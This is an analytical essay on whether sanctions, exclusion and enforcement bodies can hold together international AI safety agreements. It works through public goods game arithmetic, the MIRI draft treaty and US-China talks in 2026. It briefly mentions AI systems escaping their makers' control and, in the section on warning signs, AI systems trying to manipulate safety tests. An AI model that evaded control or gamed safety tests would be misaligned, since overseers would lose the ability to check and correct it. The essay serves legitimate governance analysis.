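# Can sanctions sustain international cooperation on AI safety?

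## Why states would cheat on an AI safety agreement, and what a sanction does

An AI safety agreement is a deal between states, legally binding or not, that limits the development of dangerous AI or sets conditions on it. It might cap the computing power that developers use to train a model, or require them to test a system before release. Dangers such as AI-run cyberattacks or systems that escape their makers' control cross borders easily, so governments have a reason to want such agreements. But they also have a reason to cheat, because a state that signs and then secretly keeps building gets the safety that the others' restraint provides as well as any benefits of its own programme. A sanction, or penalty, is a disadvantage that others deliberately impose on a party for breaking a rule, with the aim of removing the gain from cheating.

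### Restraint as a public good

Economists classify goods by whether they are rivalrous, meaning one party's use leaves less for others, and whether they are excludable, meaning someone can keep others from using them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives international examples of all four combinations. A cross-border oil reserve is a private good because it is both rivalrous and excludable. A satellite network is a club good, which is excludable but not rivalrous. Ocean fish are a common good, which is rivalrous but not excludable. A stable climate and a low risk of world war are public goods, which are neither rivalrous nor excludable.

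Protection from dangerous AI fits the last description fairly well. If one state holds back a risky system, the lower risk reaches everybody, including states that held nothing back, and nobody can exclude them from it. The state that held back releases products later, loses customers to foreign firms, and perhaps weakens its military position. Blomquist and colleagues first make this point about companies, which pay for safety measures themselves and can't capture most of the benefit. They expect the same of nations, each of which may invest too little in safety, knowing that it can benefit from the investments of others. A party that enjoys the common benefit without contributing to it is called a free rider.

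Some states may have reason to restrain their AI systems even without a treaty. In his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson described "privileged" groups, in which some member has enough at stake to supply a public good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may be in this position on AI safety. This is reasonable, since a careless laboratory may well harm its own country first, and a superpower that feared its own systems would have cause to restrain them. But it would still weigh only its own share of the danger, so it would restrain them less than would be best for all states together.

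Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable, so a government that shares its safety methods may strengthen a rival. Restraint carries less of this risk, because a government that decides not to train a model reveals very little to its rivals.

### The public goods game

Experimental economists study this problem with a laboratory exercise, the public goods game. Each of *n* players receives an endowment of *e* points and chooses an amount *c* to pay into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by *m* and divides the result equally among all players, whether they paid in or not. Player *i* therefore earns

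$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{m\,(c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n)}{n}$$

which is what the player keeps, plus the fund times its multiplier, divided by the number of players. The game poses a dilemma whenever *m* is larger than 1 and smaller than *n*. A point in the fund then adds more than a point to the group's earnings, while the player who paid it gets less than a point back.

Suppose four states each have 20 points and can contribute them to a shared fund, where each point stands for a unit of restraint. The fund is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the four. If all of them contribute everything, the fund grows from 80 points to 128, and each state gets 32. If none contributes, each keeps its 20. If one state keeps its 20 points while the other three contribute all of theirs, the fund grows from 60 to 96, and each state gets 24. The free rider ends with 44 points and the other three with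 24.

Cheating thus earns the free rider 12 points more than the 32 it would have earned by keeping the rule. Each point a state contributes returns 0.4 points to that state, so holding back 20 points saves 20 and forgoes 8. This gain is the same whatever the others do, so a government does better by cheating whether it expects the others to cheat or trusts them completely. Better relations or more transparency would not change the gain. If all four states cheat, they finish with 20 points each instead of 32.

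If the multiplier stays at 1.6, the gain from free riding grows with the size of the group. With only two states, a lone free rider earns 36 instead of 32, a gain of 4. With eight states, the gain is 16. Very few states can build the most advanced AI systems, so by this reasoning an AI safety agreement should be easier to hold than a climate treaty with nearly two hundred parties. But in a group of two, only one party is left to punish a cheat.

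Nobody has measured the multiplier for AI restraint, so the numbers only illustrate the logic. The game also treats safety as a sum, so one cheat among four removes a quarter of the protection. Real AI risk may not work this way, because one reckless developer could cause a disaster that everyone else's restraint does nothing to prevent. The three cooperators would then get much less than 24. The cheat would suffer from the disaster too, which ought to make a well-informed government more careful. But a government that thinks the disaster unlikely will still expect a payoff of about 44 from cheating.

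### Punishment, and the state that leaves it to others

The simplest response to a cheat is for the other states to stop contributing too. This threat can deter cheating if the game repeats. The cheat gains 12 points once and then loses 12 in every later round, because every state gets 20 instead of 32. Cheating therefore does not benefit a state that values each round at least half as much as the one before it. But the three states that did nothing wrong also drop to 20. With AI, carrying out the threat would mean restarting the race that the agreement was meant to stop, and a single misread signal could trigger it.

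Experimenters therefore often add a second stage to the game, in which players see what the others contributed and can spend points to reduce another player's earnings. Suppose each point spent takes 3 points from the target. If the other three states each spend 2 points on punishing the free rider, it loses 18 of its 44 points and ends with 26. It would have earned 32 by contributing, so a state that expects this punishment will contribute.

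But if one of the three doesn't join the sanction, the other two spend 4 points and take away 12. The free rider ends up with 32, the same as if it had cooperated, so the sanction no longer deters cheating.

| Outcome | Free rider | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | none | 32 each |
| None contributes | 20 each | none |
| One free rides, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 each |
| One free rides, three punish | 26 | 22 each |
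| One free rides, two punish, one stays out | 32 | 22 for each punisher, 24 for the state that stays out |

The state that stayed out of the punishing kept its promise and paid 20 points into the fund like the others, but it finished 2 points ahead of the states that punished. Economists call it a second-order free rider, meaning a party that keeps the rule but leaves others to pay for punishing cheats. States have the same incentive to free-ride on punishment as on the agreement itself, because a working deterrent is also a public good.

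If the states play the game only once, a state that cares only about its own points won't punish a cheat, because the cheating has already happened and spending 2 points recovers nothing. The cheat can work this out in advance, so in theory the option to punish changes nothing. Experiments can test whether real players reason this way. Repeating the game helps here as well. If punishment brings the cheat back into line, each punisher earns 32 points in the next round instead of 24, so it gains 8 points after spending 2. Each of the three has good reason to punish if it believes that the punishment would fail without its share, as it would in this example. In a larger or less clearly defined coalition, every member can hope that the others will do enough.

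After the full punishment in this example, the free rider has 26 points, fewer than if it had kept the rule, but its punishers have only 22. A state that cares only about its own points would regret cheating, but one that cares about its lead over its rivals would not, since honest play would have left all four level. The three punishers would each have to spend more than 2.5 points to leave the free rider behind them. Military competitors probably think at least partly in terms of the lead, so a penalty that makes cheating unprofitable may still not deter them.

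### When a penalty deters

The basic condition for deterrence is short:

$$p \times L > G$$

*G* is the gain from cheating, *L* is the loss from being punished, and *p* is the chance that the other parties catch the cheat and punish it. In the example with three punishers, *G* is 12 and *L* is 18, so *p* must be above two thirds for the threat of punishment to deter cheating.

*p* depends on both verification, the means by which parties check one another's compliance, and the members' will to act on what they find. Even if inspectors catch 80% of violations and members impose sanctions in 80% of those cases, *p* is only 0.64. The expected loss is then about 11.5 points, slightly less than the gain, so cheating is still worthwhile.

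In principle, harsher penalties can make up for weak verification. If *p*, the chance that a cheater is punished, is only one half, the loss has to exceed 24 points. Each point spent on punishment takes three from the cheater, so the three punishers have to spend more than 8 points in total, or more than 2.67 each instead of 2. This gives each of them a stronger motive not to take part, which lowers *p* again. A heavier penalty also does more damage when it falls on an innocent party.

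Whether a sanction deters cheating depends on the potential cheater's own estimates of the terms in the condition. A government that expects advanced AI to settle the balance of power will put *G* far higher than one that sees it as an ordinary industry and expects some commercial profit, so a penalty that would stop the second may not stop the first. The loss also has to come early enough to matter. If a state expects to gain a decisive lead, meaning an advantage in AI so large that later sanctions can no longer undo it, it may treat *L* as close to zero, however severe the penalties in the agreement.

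### Peer punishment, a common body and exclusion

The four-state example uses peer punishment, in which one party decides on its own to sanction another and bears the burden of doing so. States can always fall back on this form because it needs no institution or prior consent. But that burden gives each state a reason to let others punish first, and a state that decides alone is judging a dispute in which it has a stake.

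Members of an agreement can fund a common enforcement body that imposes sanctions on their behalf, which experimenters call pool punishment. If each of the four states pledges 2 points of its earnings to such a body before any state chooses whether to contribute, the body has 8 points to spend and can take 24 from a cheat. A state that keeps the rule ends with 30, its 32 less the fee. A state that cheats ends with 18, its 44 less the fee and the fine. The members pay even when nobody cheats, whereas peer punishers pay only after a violation. In exchange, the members learn which states are unwilling to pay before a crisis, while they can still respond. The second-order free rider remains, now as a state that restrains its own AI programme but skips its dues.

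Exclusion withholds benefits that only members enjoy, such as trade or access to AI chips. Members can't shut a cheating state out of the public good itself, a safer world, so they have to attach something else to the agreement, either a club good or an ordinary private good such as chips. If membership brings a separate benefit worth 15 points, a state would lose more by being excluded than the 12 points it gains by cheating. Exclusion can do little harm to the states that impose it, and sometimes they even profit by keeping more for themselves, but a country that stops selling to a large customer loses revenue.

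The threat of exclusion works only if the target has the benefit now and expects to keep it by complying. The US Commerce Department tightened export controls on AI chips again on 16 November 2026, and the new limits also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. These controls are not sanctions in the sense used here, because China and the United States had no AI safety rule that China could have broken. They also leave the United States with less to threaten to withhold. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best Nvidia chip that China can still buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for it. Washington could deter very little by threatening to withhold a chip that Chinese buyers hardly order. An offer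 to restore access to better chips might be more effective.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States and China have no binding agreement on frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. Their arrangements for discussing AI are new and fairly limited. They held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade negotiations in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, he and Donald Trump agreed on a regular AI dialogue, with the next round due in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's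 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy institute.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that either could use a direct channel to alert the other to a serious incident. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. In the terms of the game, neither state has yet promised to put a point in the fund. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements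 about who would staff the channel, which incidents a government must report, or what either side should do after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump spoke against global rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Bessent announced the most definite result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported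 that neither side had explained how this would work. It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue was separate from the summit, or what came of it. AsiaOne mentions no result from it, and puts the leaders' next meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither government has publicly described a penalty for breaking any of these commitments, and it would be hard to attach one at this stage. Without a threshold for a reportable incident, neither government could show that the other had wrongly failed to report one. A penalty would also be hard to enforce for the understanding on military AI, because an outsider would struggle to tell whether a human had really taken part in a decision to strike.

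The United States also has a domestic agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described that November as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These are promises by American firms to their own government, and China has no claim against the United States if a firm breaks them.

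## The case that sanctions can hold an agreement together

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, and most of those treaties carry no serious penalty for breaking them. Anyone who wants sanctions in an AI safety agreement has to explain why they are needed despite that record. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the best-known explanation in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was generally high but rejected other scholars' conclusion that states which break their promises mostly need advice and practical help and seldom need punishing.

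### Why well-kept treaties may prove little

Governments choose which treaties to sign and how much to promise in them. If nobody can punish cheating, negotiators will tend to write treaties that offer little temptation to cheat, and compliance will be high for that reason alone. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore looked at the depth of a treaty, meaning how far it moves a state away from what it would have done without the treaty. For example, a limit of 100 ships is shallow for a navy that planned to build only 90, and the navy will easily comply.

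Depth matters because a government without a treaty already follows the policy that suits it best. A slight change costs it almost nothing, and each further step costs more than the last. Suppose that moving *x* units away from its preferred policy costs a state *x*²/20 points. A treaty that demands 5 units then costs 1.25 points, one that demands 10 costs 5, and one that demands 20 costs 20. A state that cheats in secret saves this cost and still enjoys the others' restraint, so doubling the depth of the treaty quadruples the gain from cheating. If the chance of punishment is one half, the three treaties need penalties of more than 2.5, 10 and 40 points. (In the public goods game every unit of restraint costs the same, which makes a shallow treaty look harder to keep than it probably is.)

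The Trump–Xi understanding on keeping humans involved in major military operations may be a shallow commitment in this sense. Neither army was likely to start a war without human involvement, so perfect compliance would be little evidence that the two governments could keep a harder promise. A promise to stop training more powerful models would be much deeper, because leading firms are spending enormous sums to train them and both governments regard the technology as a source of power.

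The argument's weak point is that nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, so a defender can always call a well-kept treaty shallow. A treaty may also be shallow because governments wanted nothing more, in which case stronger penalties would not have deepened it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom give a good reason to distrust high compliance as evidence against sanctions, but other evidence is needed to show that sanctions would get states to promise more.

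Supporters also answer concerns about the damage sanctions do by noting that a threat that works is never carried out. In the four-state example, the group finished with 92 points when three states punished the free rider, against 128 when everybody cooperated. If the free rider had believed the threat, the group would have had 128. A list of the sanctions that governments actually imposed leaves out threats that worked, and so makes sanctions look less effective than they are. It is hard to say how many cases are missing, because outsiders can't tell whether a state was deterred from cheating or never considered it.

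### A club that gains by penalising outsiders

Countries must still be willing to impose the sanctions. The economist William Nordhaus addressed this problem in *Climate Clubs*, a 2015 article about why countries free-ride on each other's cuts in carbon emissions. Members of his proposed club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus thought such a club could last if its members shared something valuable, each gained more than it paid in dues, they could exclude or penalise non-members at little cost to themselves, and none wanted to leave.

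He tested the idea in a computer model that divided the world into 15 regions. Without a tariff, no large coalition held together, and the regions did little more than they would have done alone. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent made joining worthwhile for nearly every region. With a price of $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring them all in. This fits the argument about depth, since the club needed a stronger threat when it required more of its members.

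Unlike most punishments, a small tariff can leave the punisher better off. Suppose the club imports goods worth 100 points from a non-member and adds a 3 per cent tariff. Foreign sellers absorb a third of it by cutting their prices, while the club's buyers pay the rest and buy 2 per cent less. The club's governments collect about 2.9 points and its buyers lose about 2, so the club gains roughly 1 point. The non-member loses about 1 point. In the public goods game, by contrast, a peer punisher had to spend a point to take away three. A club member that left others to impose the tariff would be giving up money, so a small tariff largely removes the second-order free-rider problem.

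The advantage holds only for modest tariffs. A tariff high enough to stop the trade earns no revenue, and if buyers and sellers keep responding at the same rate, the club would lose 50 points and the outsider 25. Nordhaus also wanted changes to trade law that would permit the club's tariff and forbid retaliation against it. Without such a rule, a large trading partner could respond with its own tariff and eliminate the gain.

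A tariff on non-members can both encourage countries to join and deter members from cheating, because a member that cheated and lost its membership would face the tariff too. For a country that never joined, the tariff is not strictly a punishment for breaking a rule, since that country never accepted the rule.

For AI, the obvious sanction is to withhold advanced chips. Unlike a tariff, this brings in no revenue, but it may cost the seller little if other customers are waiting for the same chips. It also has an advantage over a tariff, because a country that pays Nordhaus's tariff can burn as much coal as before, while a country without chips will struggle to build the AI systems that tempted it to cheat. In the condition *p* × *L* > *G*, losing access to chips both raises the loss *L* and lowers the gain *G*.

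This case depends on keeping chips out of the reach of sanctioned states. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, argue that current American export controls let important technology leak to China while weakening American firms' incentive to invest. They think better controls could work. But a state that expects to smuggle chips or rent access to them will not much fear being cut off.

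Applying Nordhaus's idea to AI raises a bigger difficulty. His club works because many countries face a large common market. If the United States and China formed the core of an AI club, their combined market and chip industries would put so much pressure on third countries that very few could stay out. But the United States and China would each have only the other's sanctions to fear.

### When fear of the disaster does part of the work

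Some supporters of an agreement think the United States and China need less pressure to cooperate than the public goods game implies. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state.

Whether that holds depends on how a government rates the danger to itself. Call *q* the chance that its cheating brings about a disaster that would not have happened otherwise, and *D* the loss it would suffer in that disaster. Cheating then fails to pay if

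$$p \times L + q \times D > G$$

In the four-state example, *G* was 12 points. If a government puts *q* at 10 per cent, fear of the disaster will keep it in compliance on its own only if the government expects to lose more than 120 points, nearly four times what it earns in a round of full cooperation. If the disaster is human extinction, the loss is far greater than that, and the government needs no other deterrent. If it puts *q* at 1 per cent and expects an accident that would lose it 100 points, fear offsets only 1 point of *G*, and the penalty has to offset the other 11.

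So a penalty matters most for governments that don't believe the warnings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods, justifies enforcement in roughly this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to move world leaders. It still calls for military force to be available as a last resort, to deter even leaders who wrongly think that a reckless superintelligence project would benefit them.

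Even a government that fears the disaster may cheat if it thinks its rival is cheating. Wagman (2026) makes this the central problem in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writing that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. A government that expects its rival to race may decide it would rather face the danger in the lead than from behind. Penalties deter cheating, but they also reassure governments that would gladly comply. A Chinese official who knows that Washington would face heavy penalties for a secret project has less reason to start one in Beijing as insurance.

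### A threat to bring China to a deal

These arguments assume that an agreement exists and states need a reason to keep it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose a way to reach an agreement. They expect China to refuse any deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and they want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal". Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests an exchange in which Washington gives up the power to hold Chinese AI back and both countries slow down.

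Some invented numbers show why the threat is needed and why mutual terms make a smaller threat sufficient. Suppose an unrestricted race is worth 20 points to China, a deal that freezes it in second place is worth 10, and a deal on equal terms is worth 18. Without a threat, China refuses both deals. If throttling would do 5 points of damage, racing is worth only 15, so China accepts the equal deal but still refuses the lopsided one. To force the lopsided deal through, Washington would need to do more than 10 points of damage, which would take much heavier pressure and provoke a much stronger response.

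Throttling would become a true sanction only if Washington lifted it when China signed and restored it after a violation. China would have to believe that Washington would do both. If China expects throttling to continue whether or not it signs, it has no reason to sign. Once throttling is lifted, China again stands to gain 2 points by leaving the equal deal, unless it expects throttling to return.

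US and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, although the Chinese side counted the September 2026 dialogue as the first. A columnist for Townhall (2026), a conservative American opinion site, argues that the Geneva talks produced nothing because Washington had no leverage then, and that it has leverage now. Officials whom the columnist met complained about export controls, which is some evidence that the controls hurt. But this is one person's opinion about one failed meeting, and the talks may have failed for other reasons. The columnist's case for a deal also depends on a threat that both countries share, since a dangerous system from a Chinese company would endanger Beijing too.

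### How the MIRI draft would enforce a ban

Scher and colleagues wrote out their proposal article by article, so readers can see who would do what after a violation. The draft prohibits the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It caps the computing power developers may use for training at a level that some existing models already exceed, and it bans research that would get around the cap. This is a very deep treaty in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

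An Executive Council governs the agreement, and at the start its only members are the United States and China. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and coordinates inspections day to day. The Council acts only by consensus, and any member can veto the technical body's decisions.

The draft counts any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an accuser doesn't have to prove what the developer intended. A member that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, meaning an inspection of a suspected site at short notice. Once the Council approves, the host country has 24 hours to grant access.

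If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring or tighter restrictions, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber operations to sabotage a project, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in emergencies, trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come before Protective Actions.

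Any member with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take a Protective Action alone and without the Council's permission. It must publish a statement that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as a provocation.

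The draft's approach to states outside the agreement is very like Nordhaus's club. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but the technical body would by default refuse sales of chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and own chips as a positive incentive to join. Non-members could still rent computing power in a member's data centres, under monitoring, although they suggest that members could end this too. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the Council's approval even between members, because a country might join, build a chip industry and leave.

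A state that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment to make more. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues concede that this is hard to enforce, noting that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

| Measure in the MIRI draft | What sets it off | Who decides | What the target loses |
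|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of chip sales | Staying outside the agreement | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | New AI chips and the means to make them |
| Council measures | A violation by a member | Executive Council, by consensus | Hardware, freedom from closer monitoring, possibly trade |
| Protective Action | Credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, by anyone | Any single member, with Council review afterwards | The project and its equipment |
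| Exit conditions | A member's notice that it will withdraw | Written into the draft in advance | Large chip clusters and chip-making equipment |

### What sets off a penalty, who decides and who pays

Wagman's pact has a different kind of trigger. Its parties would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research on their own, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. When the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the parties would slow or stop named steps in development. This slowdown would apply to everyone and would not be a punishment, though a state that ignored it would deserve one. Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, does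 not expect perfect verification. She wants cheating to be detectable and the loss from it large enough to make compliance the rational choice, which is the condition *p* × *L* > *G* in words.

Warning signs track the danger itself, whereas a limit on computing power can go out of date as developers learn to do more with less. But two rivals can argue for months about whether an attempt to manipulate a test was "increasingly sophisticated". A numerical limit gives them less to argue about, provided they can measure the computing power.

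Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier systems in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. Good audits would raise *p* and so allow a milder penalty. They would also give a state a way to prove its innocence, which matters if members punish on suspicion.

The hardest question in the MIRI draft is who decides whether a member has broken the agreement. Because the Council works by consensus, a formal finding against the United States or China seems to need the accused state's own vote. Neither the article on the Council nor the one on disputes makes an accused member abstain. A great power that misused a Protective Action could block a finding against itself in the same way. In practice, the Council could judge every member except the two whose cheating would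 matter most. Against each other, those two would fall back on acting alone, which is peer punishment that the treaty permits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from taking measures it thinks necessary for its own security. They prefer to write that power into the agreement, so that potential cheats know about it and its limits are clear.

The draft also leaves some important points unsettled. It defines twenty terms but not "credible evidence", although a state could bomb a data centre on the basis of such evidence. It sets no size or duration for economic sanctions. The Council's members would pay the regular budget, so the United States and China would at first fund the inspectors between them, but the articles on disputes and Protective Actions contain no rule for sharing the cost of a penalty. A country that joined an embargo would bear its own losses,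 and a smaller member could reasonably leave the expensive parts to the two great powers.

Firms, rather than governments, bear most of the cost of trade penalties. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, published by China Focus at the University of California San Diego, cites William Norris, an expert on economic statecraft, who explains that firms do the trading and states give them incentives. A chipmaker that loses customers to an embargo has good reason to lobby against it or look for a way around it. China Focus is more hopeful about AI than about ordinary trade, because the companies that matter are still few and close to their governments. In its view, a rule negotiated now would bind them, but one negotiated in five years might not. That is plausible for the handful of firms that train the largest models, but less convincing for chips, which already pass through a long chain of sellers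 and data centres, as Bloomfield and Gordon's account of the leaks suggests.

Scher and colleagues mention one penalty that would avoid most of this expense. The United States and China could install shut-off switches in each other's large chip clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's machines. The country imposing the penalty would need no coalition and lose no customers, and the penalty would take effect immediately. But the switches would also let each country's main rival, or anyone who stole the codes, disable its most valuable computers, and neither government is likely to accept that soon.

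## The case against relying on sanctions

Some critics of sanctions think that states mostly keep agreements for reasons unrelated to punishment. These critics would fill an AI safety agreement with reporting duties and technical help. Others think that a great power would cheat if it could and that no treaty can punish it for doing so. They would either back the agreement with force or limit it to promises that states would keep anyway.

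### Breaking a treaty without meaning to

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave the standard account of the first position in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). He had been the US State Department's chief lawyer, and she had been under secretary of the Air Force. They argued that governments tend to keep treaties because they helped write them, because officials follow established rules rather than constantly recalculating the national interest, and because most people think a promise creates an obligation.

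If that is right, most breaches have some cause other than greed. The Chayeses offered three: the rule is unclear, the government lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. All three could easily arise with AI. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power used to train a model, and a firm stays under the cap but then uses as much again to improve the finished model. One government may count that as training and another as ordinary use. A government may also have no idea what a private laboratory is doing in data centres the laboratory rents abroad, or it may need two years to pass a licensing law and hire inspectors.

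In these cases the state gains nothing by cheating, so a penalty has no gain to offset. A fine will not help a ministry find out what its firms are doing, and it may lead the ministry to hide its problems. The Chayeses preferred to manage compliance through regular reports, inspections, technical help, and procedures for settling what a rule means. A state that still fell short would have to explain itself to the others. The Chayeses thought this would put considerable pressure on it, since a modern state depends on being a member in good standing of many international bodies. They had little faith in economic and military penalties, which treaties seldom authorise and governments seldom use.

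A Cold War dispute suggests that patience can work even on a deliberate breach. In 1983 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The treaty had no penalties, only a commission for raising complaints. Washington complained for six years, until Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. But the Reagan administration had also put pressure on Moscow by refusing to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood, and six years would be a very long time to wait in AI.

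Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that states comply so readily because they promise so little, and this objection has some force here. The managerial view is most convincing for the routine parts of an agreement, such as reporting and testing, and least convincing for a secret project that could change the balance of power. Inspectors would probably find both honest mistakes and deliberate cheating, and would have to distinguish them.

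### When restraint already pays

States don't need the threat of sanctions to do what is already in their interest, and Martin and Kelly think mutual restraint on frontier AI is in the interest of both the United States and China. Whether they are right depends on how each government ranks four outcomes: both restrain, both race, it races alone, or it restrains alone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show in *Against racing to AGI* which rankings would make the claim true. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every intellectual task. They start with the ranking they attribute to people who want to race, then revise it as they add their own arguments.

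| A government's view of the race | Both restrain | It races alone | Both race | It restrains alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner dominates everyone | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is dangerous and the winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. In the middle row, racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy there, but that is true only in the narrow sense that racing is not better in every case. Their case therefore depends on the bottom row, where safety research, shared standards and a lower risk of war make mutual restraint worth more than winning alone.

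Game theorists call this last situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone, so each hunts the stag only if they expect the other to. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in Fortune (2026), think that US-China competition over AI is more like this than like a race. If *r* is the chance that the rival restrains itself, the expected value in the bottom row is 5*r* for restraint and 3*r* + (1 − *r*) for racing, so restraint is better when *r* exceeds one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little, but every stag hunt has one.

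Suppose that Washington ranks the outcomes as in the bottom row and Beijing as in the top one. Beijing races whatever Washington does. Washington expects this and races too, since that earns it 1 instead of 0. One government's ranking is therefore enough to cause a race that the other badly wanted to avoid. A penalty of 2 points for racing alone would change Beijing's choice, but only if Beijing were more than two-thirds sure that Washington would hold back. So even if Martin and Kelly's claim is true of one power, a penalty could still help restrain the other.

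### Does fear of disaster hold a state back?

In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a shared danger does not have its expected effect of pulling both rankings towards restraint. The model assumes that a state cannot make a global catastrophe less likely by waiting, because its rival may deploy a dangerous system anyway. The expected harm from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether or not the state waits, so it cancels out of the calculation. In the terms used earlier, *q* is zero, because the state's own cheating adds nothing to the danger.

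The paper contrasts this with nuclear weapons. A state considering a first strike needs a prize *V* of at least

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

where *I* is the cost of attacking, *D* the damage it suffers if the strike fails, and *π* the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal. With *I* at 1, *D* at 100 and *π* at 10 per cent, the prize has to reach 910 points. If *D* doubles, it has to reach 1,810. A more terrible war thus makes a first strike less attractive, whereas in the AI model a more terrible accident changes nothing.

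The weak point in this argument is the assumption that holding back doesn't lower the risk of disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that when one state races, its rival becomes more likely to race too, out of fear and because a deal looks hopeless. If so, holding back lowers the risk, and that reduction has to be part of a state's decision about whether to race. The disagreement is about how the rival would respond, which can't be settled with algebra.

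States may differ in strength as well as in belief. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard, each of which either pauses or races. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Depending on the size of the lead and the cost of losing control, both states pause, both race, each pauses only if the other does, or the leader pauses while the laggard races.

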